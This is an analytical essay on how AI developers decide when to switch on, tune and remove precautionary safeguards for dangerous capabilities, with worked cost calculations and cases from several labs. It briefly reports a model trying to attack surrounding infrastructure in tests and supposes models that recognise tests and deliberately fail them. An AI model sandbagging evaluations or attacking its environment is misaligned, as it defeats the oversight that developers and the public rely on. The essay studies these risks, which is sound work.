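This is strong evidence that Astra was dangerous without safeguards. It is slightly weaker evidence that Astra met the definition of Critical, which requires exploits in "many" systems. OpenAI's announcement describes complete attacks on one browser and one operating system, but doesn't give the total number of systems Astra succeeded on. A strict reader could reasonably ask for that number before calling the model Critical. But two such attacks seem more than enough to trigger safeguards.

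Before release, OpenAI strengthened Astra's refusals, so that it turned down 91.5% of harmful requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and accepted that its checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate users. It also tested whether Astra would attack the surrounding infrastructure when given a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of these tests, while Astra never did.

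OpenAI's two-week pause in training was a separate decision, made after the Hugging Face break-in described earlier. Astra had no part in the break-in, but the pause covered some of its training. OpenAI used the time to isolate its training systems and improve its monitoring. It held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra beyond the two weeks, and restarted one of them on August 28, four days before it announced the Critical finding. The pause isn't evidence for or against the August 6 decision, because it was a response to a security failure that had already happened and would have made sense even if Astra had been far below Critical.

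### Decisions that stopped short of full activation

In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate an entry-level researcher's work, but published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. It had already promised such a report for any frontier model clearly stronger than Opus 4.5, so the report didn't depend on a judgment the company found increasingly hard to make.

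If SmarterX's account is right, the verdict depended on an internal survey of 16 employees, which is weak evidence. People who use a model every day know a lot about it, but these employees also work for the company that wants to release it.

METR reviewed two of Anthropic's arguments about Opus 4.6 and was much more critical of the second. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly. In its wider risk report that month, Anthropic also argued that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the report did not adequately support this claim. Under a rule-out standard, an inadequate argument for safety is enough to activate safeguards, even though METR's conclusion does not mean that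 the risk was high.

Later evidence can't easily settle whether the February verdict was right, because Anthropic replaced its policy two weeks later. The new threshold for AI research concerns a doubling in the pace of progress, so when Anthropic told securities regulators in November that it had met the threshold, it was applying a different test from the one it used in February.

The June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 reports different judgments on two biological thresholds. CB-1 covers help for people with basic training who want to make known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 covers help with new weapons that could do far more damage. Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1 but judged that it fell short of CB-2, which it called "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help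 well-resourced attackers.

Those statements are only just compatible. In the system card for the next model, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic explains that a CB-2 model could functionally replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. A model might save such experts months of work without being able to replace them. Anthropic revised the CB-2 threshold on May 26, two weeks before it launched Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so its June verdict isn't directly comparable with earlier ones.

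A mistaken verdict on CB-2 would have mattered less for Fable 5 than for Mythos 5. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, which gave it some protection against CB-2 misuse whatever the verdict. Vetted users could access Mythos 5 with fewer safeguards, so Anthropic relied more on its vetting for that model.

Anthropic's wording on CB-1 also changed that year. In June it "treated" Mythos 5 as having the capability, and in September it judged that Mythos 5.1 did have it. Sixteen months after first activating ASL-3, the company had concluded that one of its models could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known weapon. This supports the original forecast that the hazard was near, but not the claim that Opus 4 already posed it.

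Google's decision about Gemini 4 Argon is harder to classify. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an AFP report, says that on September 30 Google withheld its most powerful model from the public for the time being. A developer can restrict a model over safety concerns without finding that it has reached, or might have reached, a threshold such as one of Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels. For example, Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold when Mythos Preview appeared in April, yet two months later the company put strict cybersecurity filters on Fable 5. Unless Google names a threshold, its decision is best counted as a limited release rather than a precautionary activation.

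### Why these cases do not give an error rate

By December 2026, the four clearest precautionary activations stood as follows:

| Outcome | Model and trigger | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Confirmed** | Astra, Critical in cybersecurity (August 2026) | OpenAI found 25 days later that the model met the threshold |
| **Unresolved** | Claude Opus 4, ASL-3 for biological weapons (May 2025) | The wet-lab trial was inconclusive; Anthropic judged that a successor had the capability |
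| **Unresolved** | ChatGPT agent, High in biology (July 2025) | OpenAI applied the same classification to later models |
| **Unresolved** | GPT-5.3-Codex, High in cybersecurity (February 2026) | OpenAI assessed later models as High |
| **Reversed** | None | |

The Commerce Department reversed its order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but the dispute was about Fable's safeguards, not what the underlying model could do.

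The table shows one correct activation and three open cases, so the share of false alarms could be anything from zero to three in four. In the earlier worked example, the safety officer used the best cutoff for a 99-to-1 cost ratio and was right in only about one activation in four. The record so far is consistent with both that officer's accuracy and a developer that is always right. Even if all three open cases turned out to be correct, the long-run share of false alarms could still be as high as about 53%.

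The table also can't show how often developers miss a dangerous capability. To estimate that, someone would have to retest the models they cleared, such as Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.6. Otherwise, a miss might be discovered only after an attack.

An absence of attacks isn't much evidence either, because the safeguards are there to prevent them. Anthropic came close to testing what happens without safeguards, by accident. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 the company's classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access. If one person in a million would try to make a biological weapon, a group of that size has about a 5% chance of including one. A lack of attacks by contractors would therefore be almost no evidence of what the models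 could do for an attacker.

All four activations also rest on the developer's own verdict. OpenAI set the Critical threshold, chose most of the tests and decided that Astra had passed them. A developer has little reason to pay for a study that might show an old precaution was unnecessary, since it would be admitting a mistake about a model few customers still use. It has even less reason to look for a miss. Outside reviewers sometimes disagree with developers, as METR did when it criticized Anthropic, but METR relied partly on non-public material that Anthropic chose to share.

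The speed of new releases is the easiest of these problems to mitigate. A proposal written for METR is to run a large trial about every six months, alongside the quick tests that developers run on each model. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, and most of that cost would stay the same if the next trial included another model. The proposal assumes that developers can tighten their safeguards after a release, so it wouldn't suit a model whose weights are already public.

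Such a trial could include Opus 4 as well as the newest models. A model's weights don't change after release, so a new launch wouldn't make the Opus 4 results out of date, as it would for a study of the frontier. The trial would need more participants or easier tasks, since only nine of 153 people finished last time. The result would come too late to matter much for Opus 4 itself, but it would show whether evidence like Anthropic's in May 2025 tends to come from a model that is really dangerous. The next safety officer who sees a score just below the threshold could use that information.

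## Choosing safeguards that are cheaper to activate by mistake

A developer that can't tell whether a model is dangerous can still choose a safeguard that costs little if activated by mistake. Each safeguard has its own cutoff probability, $C/(eL)$. Suppose an unprotected capable model would cause an expected loss of 1,000. A narrow filter that costs 1 and prevents half of that loss is worth using if the probability that the model is capable is above 1/500, or 0.2%. A release delay that costs 50 and prevents 90% of the loss is worth using only above 50/900, or about 5.6%. At a probability of 3%, the developer should switch on the filter and release the model on time. If the model turns out to lack the capability, the developer will have wasted 1 rather than the 50 that a delay would have cost.

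A safeguard's cutoff also depends on which others are already running. With the filter on, a loss of 500 remains. A delay that would prevent 90% of that saves 450, so its cutoff doubles to about 11%. A developer that assesses each safeguard as if it were the only one will activate too many.

The same comparison works for two versions of one safeguard. Suppose a broad filter costs 20 and prevents 70% of the loss. Its cutoff is 20/700, or 2.9%. But it costs 19 more than the narrow filter and prevents only 200 more in losses, so it is better than the narrow filter only above 19/200, or 9.5%. Between 2.9% and 9.5%, the broad filter is better than no filter but worse than the narrow one.

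Some safeguards are also much easier to undo than others. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* sorts current practice into changes to the model (filtering its training data and adjusting its behaviour afterwards), controls on its use (monitoring and access limits), and evaluations before release. A developer can loosen an access limit in a day, but restoring knowledge left out of the training data takes more training. This is a reason to prefer controls on use while the hazard is uncertain, although they don't work once the weights have been stolen.

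### Narrow filters

Anthropic's biosecurity advisers thought AI would increase the danger most by helping with long, error-prone processes that require repeated questions. The company built its first ASL-3 classifiers around that threat, so it did not aim to block single, easily found facts such as the chemical formula for sarin. It sorted uses of the model into three categories (prohibited, permissible but relevant to the threat, and clearly permissible) so that the classifiers could learn to tell them apart.

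A filter meant to stop long harmful processes can be useful even if it misses most individual answers. If an attacker needs 20 harmful answers and the filter has an independent 10% chance of stopping each one, the attacker gets all 20 only about 12% of the time. This calculation doesn't hold if the attacker finds a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets past the safeguards, because if it works on the first question, it will probably work on the other 19. Anthropic concentrated on universal jailbreaks for roughly this reason.

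A narrow filter misses dangers outside its scope. The first ASL-3 classifiers covered only biological weapons, so Anthropic relied mainly on the model's refusal training to handle requests about chemical weapons.

Dangerous work and legitimate research sometimes can't be cleanly separated. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Blocking all such work would stop legitimate medical research, but a filter that allows it will let some attackers through.

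Building a narrow filter also takes time. To narrow Fable 5's biology filter, Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules, consulting experts inside and outside the company, and retraining the classifier. A developer that wants a narrow filter ready on the day of an inconclusive test result has to build it beforehand.

### Exemptions for vetted users

A developer can lift a filter for people it has checked instead of narrowing it for everyone. In 2025, Anthropic offered exemptions from some classifier actions to organisations it had an established relationship with, after checking that they were legitimate, had basic security and had followed its usage policy. It kept monitoring them and reserved the right to turn the classifiers back on. Version 3.4 of its policy still includes such exemptions.

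Suppose a filter costs 10, mostly in lost professional work, and prevents half of the expected loss of 1,000 from a dangerous model. It is worth activating when the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds 10/500, or 2%. If exemptions for defenders and researchers halve the cost but let through enough attackers to reduce the share prevented to 45%, this cutoff falls to 5/450, or 1.1%. The exemptions save 5 whether or not the model is dangerous but add 50 to the expected loss if it is, so they are worthwhile only while the probability of danger is below 10%. The true limit is probably somewhat higher, because a more capable model is also more useful to the people who get exemptions.

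By November 2026, Anthropic had separate vetting programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists both as ways to get access to Mythos, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to monitor for misuse. According to Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards*, members of the cybersecurity programme must accept data retention, except for organisations that already have an exemption. Some hospitals and law firms may be unable to accept that condition, even if they are trustworthy.

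OpenAI's equivalent for cybersecurity is Daybreak. Under the terms OpenAI published in November, Daybreak's Blue tier reduces refusals for verified defensive work such as analysing malware and checking patches. To use it, individuals need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key. The Red tier covers penetration testing and writing exploits, and accepts applications only from organisations. Approved users get the standard safeguards unless they or their administrators switch Daybreak on, which limits the damage if someone uses an approved account for ordinary work.

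Blue members still get the standard safeguards on Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's most restricted general-purpose models, so the exemption doesn't help them there yet. In September, OpenAI was planning to extend Astra's advanced cybersecurity skills to Blue members after its initial testers, and it is still working on that. A security team with Blue approval can get fewer refusals by switching to GPT-6 Sol, but it has to give up Astra to do so.

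Biologists had a similar wait for Anthropic's strongest models. In August, *Expanding support for scientists* reported that a Mythos access programme had only just enrolled its first participants. OpenAI concedes in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers, and it offers relief to select institutions that have service agreements with it. A developer should count an exemption as reducing $C$ only once people can use it, and only for those who can realistically qualify.

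Vetting can also admit the wrong people, because credentials show what someone does for a living, not what they intend. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026) counts five cases. In one case described in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, a researcher in an unsupported region connected through American infrastructure with an automatically generated account. An identity check would probably have stopped that account, but it's less clear that one would stop a practising virologist at a real institution.

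Anthropic also found requests that came through a platform shared by many life scientists, including virologists with ties to military institutions. Approving such a platform would in effect approve everyone who uses it. OpenAI forbids Daybreak members to pass their access to customers, but TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* describes an expansion that lets some companies build the models into products for their own clients. In those cases, OpenAI has to rely partly on the companies' checks.

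### A sensitive test followed by a more precise one

A developer can also reduce the harm from mistakes by correcting them sooner. Google DeepMind sets *alert thresholds* below its Critical Capability Levels, meant to warn it if a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind examines how close it is to the critical level, with outside experts if needed, and plans a response. The latest version of its framework listed in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* is 3.1.

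The safety officer in the earlier worked example had a sensitive first test, which flagged 99.5% of capable models and 73% of the others. Suppose a slower second test detects 98% of capable models and flags only 10% of the others. If the two tests' errors are independent, requiring a positive result on both detects about 97.5% of capable models ($0.995 \times 0.98$) and flags 7.3% of the others ($0.73 \times 0.10$). For 1,000 models, a fifth of them capable, the results would be:

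| | Capable models (200) | Other models (800) |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged by the first test** | 199 | 584 |
| **Then cleared by the second test** | 4 | 526 |
| **Flagged by both tests** | 195 | 58 |

After two positive results, the probability that a model is capable is about 77%, up from about 25% after one. The second test eliminates 526 false alarms but adds four misses, or about 132 fewer false alarms per added miss. That is a good trade for the officer, who considers a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss were more than 132 times as bad, the officer should leave the safeguards on even if the second test cleared the model, so running it would be pointless for this decision.

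The officer also needs temporary safeguards during the second test. If that test takes two months, 199 capable models would each run unprotected for that time without them, or about 33 years in total. With temporary safeguards, and if safeguards otherwise stay on for a year, the 800 harmless models would spend a total of about 146 years under unnecessary safeguards, compared with 584 if the officer relied on the first test alone. OpenAI followed this sequence with Astra, restricting the model first and reaching its verdict 25 days later.

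In practice, the errors of different tests are rarely independent. For example, both tests might overrate a model that writes fluently about laboratory work. If the first test had also wrongly flagged every harmless model that the second wrongly flagged, the false alarm rate would be 10% instead of 7.3%.

Overlap between the tests' misses, by contrast, does no harm under this rule if the measured detection rates are right, since a model that either test misses doesn't trigger the safeguard anyway. But the measured rates may be wrong. Suppose a tenth of capable models recognise tests and deliberately fail them, and none of the models used to measure the tests did so. The officer then misses about 12% of capable models instead of 2.5%. More tests of the same kind won't help, so the second test should use a different kind of evidence. The officer should also send it a random sample of the models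 that the first test cleared, because otherwise nobody would discover what the first test overlooks.

An alert can also become less effective if the developer raises its threshold. Google DeepMind may update an alert threshold that a model has reached if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. It may also adjust thresholds if fast progress makes its safety margin too small. Raising a threshold is a sensible way to fix an alert that triggers too early, but a team under pressure to release has an obvious reason to conclude that the alert was too sensitive. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. Requiring someone outside the release team to approve any increase would help, as would publishing the old and new thresholds.

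### Warning levels between the biological thresholds

A 2026 proposal would add warning levels between Anthropic's two biological thresholds, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. It responded to the June decision on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, in which Anthropic judged that the model fell short of CB-2 but still took precautions against that threat. The thresholds would remain as red lines. The new levels would track particular bottlenecks in developing a weapon, using results a developer can collect, such as how long trial participants take to finish a step or how much human correction the model needs.

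The reason for the proposal is that it is harder to show that a model has crossed CB-2 than to argue that it hasn't. Showing it requires evidence about the whole path from design to use, which nobody can ethically test from end to end, while a developer can argue the opposite by pointing to one missing or doubtful step. Suppose the path has five steps and testers are 90% sure that the model can handle each. If the steps are independent, the probability that it can handle all five is 59% ($0.9^5$). A developer that waits for proof could honestly report that the model has not crossed the threshold, even though the model can probably handle each step.

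A rule-out standard would solve the same problem without new levels, because 59% is far above any sensible cutoff for a filter. The case for warning levels is therefore mainly practical. Experts who can't agree on the probability of a catastrophe may still agree that a model halved the time needed for one step. If the developer committed in advance to act on that result, it would find it harder to explain the result away, and outsiders could more easily check whether it had kept that commitment.

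Two developers' policies already contain similar ideas. Anthropic notes in its policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research, with less demanding safeguards. Google DeepMind's Tracked Capability Level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons covers help that creates a material risk of significant but not severe harm. This level is intermediate, but Google DeepMind defines it by the size of the harm, so testers still have to judge the whole path to an attack.

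Warning levels would also require someone to choose the bottlenecks, set a cutoff for each and decide what it triggers. If four levels each had an independent 10% chance of a false alarm on a harmless model, 34% of harmless models would set off at least one. A real improvement at one step may also matter little if another step still stops nearly everyone.

Publishing the levels could be dangerous. In 2025, Anthropic withheld details of its main threat scenarios to avoid encouraging misuse, and a public list of bottlenecks would show attackers where to concentrate. A developer could give the full list to a government agency or an outside auditor and publish only the number of levels and the response to each. That would remove some of the transparency that makes the proposal attractive.

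Warning levels are worth adding if the first response is small. After a worrying result at one step, a developer could reasonably run a deeper test and add a narrow filter, because a false alarm would waste little. If each level triggered a release delay, the developer would probably spend its time arguing about cutoffs and might set them too high to be useful.

### When to remove a safeguard

When Anthropic reserved the right to remove Opus 4's ASL-3 protections, it set no date and required no particular test. A usable rule for removing safeguards has to specify what evidence is enough, who decides and when.

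The probability cutoff for removing a safeguard is lower than the one for activating it, because the cost of building it is already sunk. Suppose a filter costs 4 to build and 1 a year to run, and would prevent a loss of 500 in its first year if the model has the capability. It is worth building for that year if the probability of the capability is above 1%, but once built, it is worth keeping if the probability is above 0.2%. At 0.5%, a developer would be right to keep an existing filter but not to build a new one.

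This makes a cheap filter hard to remove. To bring a probability of 10% below 0.2%, a clean result has to cut the odds about 55-fold. The second test in the example, which is far better than most real ones, would cut them only 45-fold, leaving a probability of about 0.25%. A release delay with a cutoff of 5.6% is much easier to end, because halving the odds is enough. The developer should therefore reconsider each safeguard separately, starting with the most expensive.

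The evidence for removing safeguards should come from a different kind of test than the one that prompted their activation. Testers should run this test with the safeguards off and report how often it detects the capability in a model known to have it. The upper end of the resulting range for the probability that the model has the capability should be below the removal cutoff. A year without attacks is not enough evidence to remove the safeguards.

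The safety officer should decide whether to remove a safeguard after a reviewer with no stake in the product has published an opinion on the evidence. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* criticises Anthropic for relying largely on subjective evidence about chemical and biological risk without disclosing any outside assessment of that evidence. Others would find it hard to trust a removal made on that basis.

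Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and it would be convenient to schedule the review for the same date. The rule should also set a default in case nobody reaches a decision by then. A release delay should lapse unless the officer renews it with reasons, while a filter that does little harm if unneeded should stay on until the officer removes it. After a removal, the developer should keep the filter ready to switch back on and treat any later publication of the weights as a new decision.

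By December 2026, no developer had publicly withdrawn a precautionary safeguard because later tests showed that the model lacked the capability. In the closest cases, developers relaxed precautions for other reasons. Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology filter after improving the classifier, but maintained that the model could give a malicious user significant help. OpenAI restarted its large training run because new protections were in place, not because it had found the run harmless.

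Anthropic has relaxed some requirements by rewriting its policy. In October 2024 it dropped a commitment to protect ASL-2 models against distillation, in which someone trains a new model on another model's answers, reasoning that ASL-2 models had not reached dangerous capabilities. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. It reasoned that its main biological threat involved many users getting around the filters rather than a few employees stealing the weights. Both changes may have been right, but they altered the standard for every model it covered, so they are not examples of a developer testing one model and finding its safeguards unnecessary.

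There are good reasons for removal to be rare. A filter costs little to run once it exists, and the next model will probably need it anyway. Anthropic now plans to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections for models that pass the first biological threshold, so it has little use for a procedure to remove them. A developer may also replace a model before anyone finishes a study good enough to show that it doesn't need the safeguard. The lack of removals is therefore weak evidence that the original activations were correct. A better sign would be a developer that runs the test at its review date and publishes the result, even if it then keeps the safeguard.

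## Reporting an activation and keeping warnings credible

When a developer announces that it has activated safeguards, outsiders learn little about the model if the trigger is sensitive. In the earlier worked example, the safety officer's activation raised the probability that the model had the capability only from 20% to 25.5%. Even if three laboratories independently ran equally sensitive tests on the same model and all got positive results, the probability would be only about 39%.

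The officer knows much more than the announcement reveals. On the example's test, a model that scores 0 has about a 3% chance of having the capability, and a model that scores 3 has about a 93% chance. Both scores are above the officer's cutoff, so they lead to the same announcement. An outsider who hears only that the safeguards are on would estimate a 25.5% chance for either model, which is much too high for the first and much too low for the second.

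### Anthropic's "weak external case"

Anthropic originally planned that when a model reached an important threshold, the company would add safeguards and then use its evidence to urge other developers and governments to act. In February 2026, it reported that the second part of this plan had mostly not worked. Some of its models had clearly approached a threshold, but it couldn't tell whether they had passed it. It activated the safeguards anyway, and conceded that its uncertainty left it with a "weak external case" for industry-wide action. It also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation, so stronger evidence might not have been enough.

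Weak evidence can still justify a light measure such as a filter, which requires much less evidence than a pause. Anthropic's uncertainty therefore weakened the case for burdensome collective action much more than the case for filters. If a developer reports only whether a model has crossed a threshold, readers may miss this difference and take "not proven" as a reason to do nothing.

Anthropic now publishes risk reports that connect its models' capabilities with specific threats and existing safeguards, then assess the overall risk. In some circumstances it must also appoint outside reviewers, who see the report with few or no redactions and comment on it publicly. In February the company said its current models didn't yet require this review, although it was already running pilots.

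### Whether to report a verdict or a probability

Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether scientists should give verdicts at all. The dispute concerns *inductive risk*, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner would require more confidence that a drug didn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles was sound. Rudner also asked how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever framed the question that way.

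Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses and let others decide whether to accept them. Suppose tests suggest that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. A doctor who might give it to a child needs to be surer of this than a vet who might give it to a pet monkey. If a scientist declares the batch safe or unsafe, the standard behind that verdict will be wrong for at least one of them. Always using the strictest standard doesn't help, because the vet would then reject vaccine that was good enough for the monkey. If the scientist gives both of them the same probability, each can make the right decision.

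Readers of capability reports have different cutoffs. In the earlier examples, the cutoff was 1% for a safety officer, 25% for a legislator and 90% for a researcher, so no single yes-or-no verdict could serve all three.

Rudner had already considered and rejected this answer. A scientist who reports a probability of 30% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 30%, and must have decided that the evidence for that hypothesis was strong enough. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered Rudner's objection one of the most serious difficulties for this view and conceded that such difficulties might be fatal. He also admitted that the view looks nothing like ordinary science. Electrodynamics textbooks, for example, present Maxwell's equations as laws, without attaching a probability.

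In *Inductive risk and values in science*, Douglas (2000) makes Rudner's objection more concrete by arguing that the consequences of error matter during research, when scientists choose methods, classify data and interpret results. For example, in studies of dioxins, a group of toxic industrial by-products, pathologists disagreed about which slides of rat liver showed tumours. Counting every borderline slide as a tumour makes false positives more likely, and counting none makes false negatives more likely. Any probability later calculated from the count depends on that choice.

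People who test AI models make similar choices. In Anthropic's trial of plans for acquiring a biological weapon, someone had to decide how serious a mistake must be to count as a critical failure. If strict grading gives a probability of 10% and lenient grading gives 30%, the developer should report both numbers and explain the difference. The safety officer with a 1% threshold and the researcher with a 90% threshold can then ignore the dispute, because either number leads them to the same decision, but the legislator with a 25% threshold can't ignore it and will know which part of the evidence to examine.

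In *Must the Scientist Make Value Judgments?* (1960), the philosopher Isaac Levi separated deciding what to believe from deciding how to act. For a developer, the capability finding is a belief and activating safeguards is an action. Jeffrey's advice to report a probability suits the finding, since outsiders will use it for purposes the developer can't foresee. But a probability can't settle whether to activate the safeguards, because they will be either on or off and somebody has to weigh the two errors. A developer should therefore publish both a probability and its decision, and clearly distinguish the two.

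### What tornado warnings show about false alarms

If a sensitive trigger produces many false alarms, people may stop responding to it. Weather researchers have studied this problem for tornado warnings. About 75% of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, which is almost the same as the share of the safety officer's activations that involve a harmless model.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes in the United States between 1986 and 2004 caused more deaths and injuries in areas with a higher false alarm ratio, the share of warnings that no tornado followed. After adjusting for other influences on casualties, they estimated that an increase of one standard deviation in the ratio raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%. The study didn't observe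 whether individuals ignored warnings, and areas with more false alarms might also have differed in ways the adjustments missed.

Surveys have produced weaker and less consistent results. *Cry Wolf Effect?* combines four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States with local records of false alarms. Residents overestimated how accurate warnings were, and their estimates had no clear relation to their county's record. The county's record also didn't predict whether they would take protective action. Other researchers found that a county's false alarm ratio predicted how people responded, but not what they thought the ratio was. They also found that people disagreed widely about what counts as a false alarm.

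An experiment can separate the effect of false alarms from other differences between places. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) asked participants to decide repeatedly whether to salt a town's roads before a possible freeze, and varied how often a decision aid's advice was a false alarm. Very high and very low false alarm rates both led to worse decisions, but a slightly lower rate made no significant difference. Including a probability with the forecast improved both participants' decisions and their willingness to follow the advice. This gives Jeffrey some practical support, although the participants were risking points rather than their lives.

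The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* (2017) reports that forecasters had begun to require stronger evidence before issuing a tornado warning, while their skill had stayed the same. They raised fewer false alarms but missed more tornadoes and gave people less time to take cover. Simmons saw merit in the change because tornadoes are more likely to kill people in places with more false alarms.

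The size of the tornado effect probably doesn't carry over to AI. People need to take shelter within minutes of a tornado warning, and they soon learn whether a tornado came. When a developer activates a safeguard, the public usually doesn't have to do anything, and nobody may ever learn whether the activation was necessary. People may therefore lose trust after a correct activation that prevented an attack, or keep trusting a developer whose activations were all mistaken. Officials, other developers and the staff who maintain important software most need to believe the next warning. Many of them can use a probability or a technical explanation, so they don't have to rely only on how often past warnings came true.

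Two security scares in late 2026 are closer to the AI case. In October, researchers discovered flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and people feared that much of the internet would go offline. *AI's growing "cry wolf" problem strikes again* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the flaws turned out to be much harder to exploit than early warnings suggested. At the start of December, rumours spread that AI had broken the encryption that protects the internet, and cryptocurrencies lost about $200 billion in value within 24 hours.

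The second scare began with real discoveries. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how, on December 2, the US National Security Agency cited private disclosures from AI companies and called for encryption upgrades to be sped up immediately. The same day, the agency and two other government bodies said separately that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Both statements could be true, since replacing encryption takes a long time, but even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge the danger. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed and suggested in a post he later deleted that the findings were worse than breaking RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption.

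On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that they had found weaknesses in some current encryption. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. They withheld the technical details but gave worried readers most of what they needed to know. Sabin reports that much of the damage had been done by then, and warns that fewer people may believe the next warning, even if the danger is as dire as it sounds. The fear is reasonable, but nobody has yet measured whether these scares made people less likely to respond.

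A developer could account for lost trust when setting its cutoff. Suppose a safeguard costs 10 and would prevent a loss of 1,000 if the model is capable, so the cutoff is a 1% chance that the model is capable. If each false alarm also makes 2% of people ignore a later warning that would have saved 500 in total, the cost of a false alarm rises from 10 to 20 and the cutoff rises to about 2%. The extra cost comes from what the developer told people, so if it can announce the activation without implying that the model is dangerous, it can keep the cutoff at 1%.

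### Whether danger warnings are advertising

Some critics think that developers exaggerate danger because a product that sounds dangerous also sounds powerful. OpenAI faced this charge in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a model that could write fluent text, but withheld the full version for fear of misuse. In *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019), OpenAI called this an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. That report didn't prove the warning was hype, because OpenAI had warned about what people might do with the model, and a few months of limited access couldn't show whether they eventually would.

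Developers have since made the same charge against each other. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos to selected organisations and warned about its cybersecurity skills. Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, who called this "clearly incredible marketing" and compared it to threatening people with a bomb and then offering to sell them a bomb shelter "for $100 million". Less than four months later, OpenAI announced that its model Astra might have critical cybersecurity capabilities and also limited the strongest skills to a small group of testers.

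Commentators drew opposite conclusions from that summer's warnings. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that AI insiders who warn of human extinction are really claiming that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. Seymour adds that such warnings distract people from the harm AI already does. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) thinks people should take recent reports of AI's destructive power at face value, be afraid and regulate aggressively.

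After the encryption scare, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci revived the charge that AI companies profit from such panics. Parekh (2026) summarises her essay in *The 'AI Fear Arbitrage', and Who Profits from the Panic*, but is inclined to disagree with her. On the morning of November 30, while people were sharing rumours about broken encryption, Anthropic's chief executive called for more regulation of advanced AI and the company's share price jumped. Anthropic didn't publish the research behind the rumours until that evening, and it was much less alarming than they had suggested. This sequence shows that a company can benefit from a panic, but not that Anthropic started one or that the panic caused the jump.

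OpenAI replies that the public and the safety and security communities ought to know about a possible shift in capabilities. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the OpenAI safety researcher Boaz Barak, who was "proud that we are erring on the side of caution". OpenAI also delayed parts of its own product. Anthropic's admission in February that its evidence was ambiguous also counts against the advertising theory, since a company that wanted to make its models sound as dangerous as possible would have little reason to publish it.

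A developer's motive for issuing a warning matters less than how often it would issue the same warning about a harmless model. Suppose developers would announce a danger for 95% of dangerous models and, because they welcome the publicity, for 80% of harmless ones. If a model had a 20% chance of being dangerous, an announcement would raise that chance only to about 23%. If a warning also required a costly delay, developers might issue it for only 20% of harmless models but still for 95% of dangerous ones, and the chance would rise to about 54%. A warning therefore deserves more weight if issuing it hurts the developer. Restricted access is harder to interpret, because restricting a model can lose the developer customers or let it charge the remaining ones more, which was Altman's complaint.

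A warning that goes against a developer's own interests can still be mistaken, because a sincere developer may misread its own tests. Independent testing is a better check on both sincerity and accuracy. OpenAI had promised outside tests of Astra, but its September 1 announcement included no results from them, so readers at that point had to rely on the company's account.

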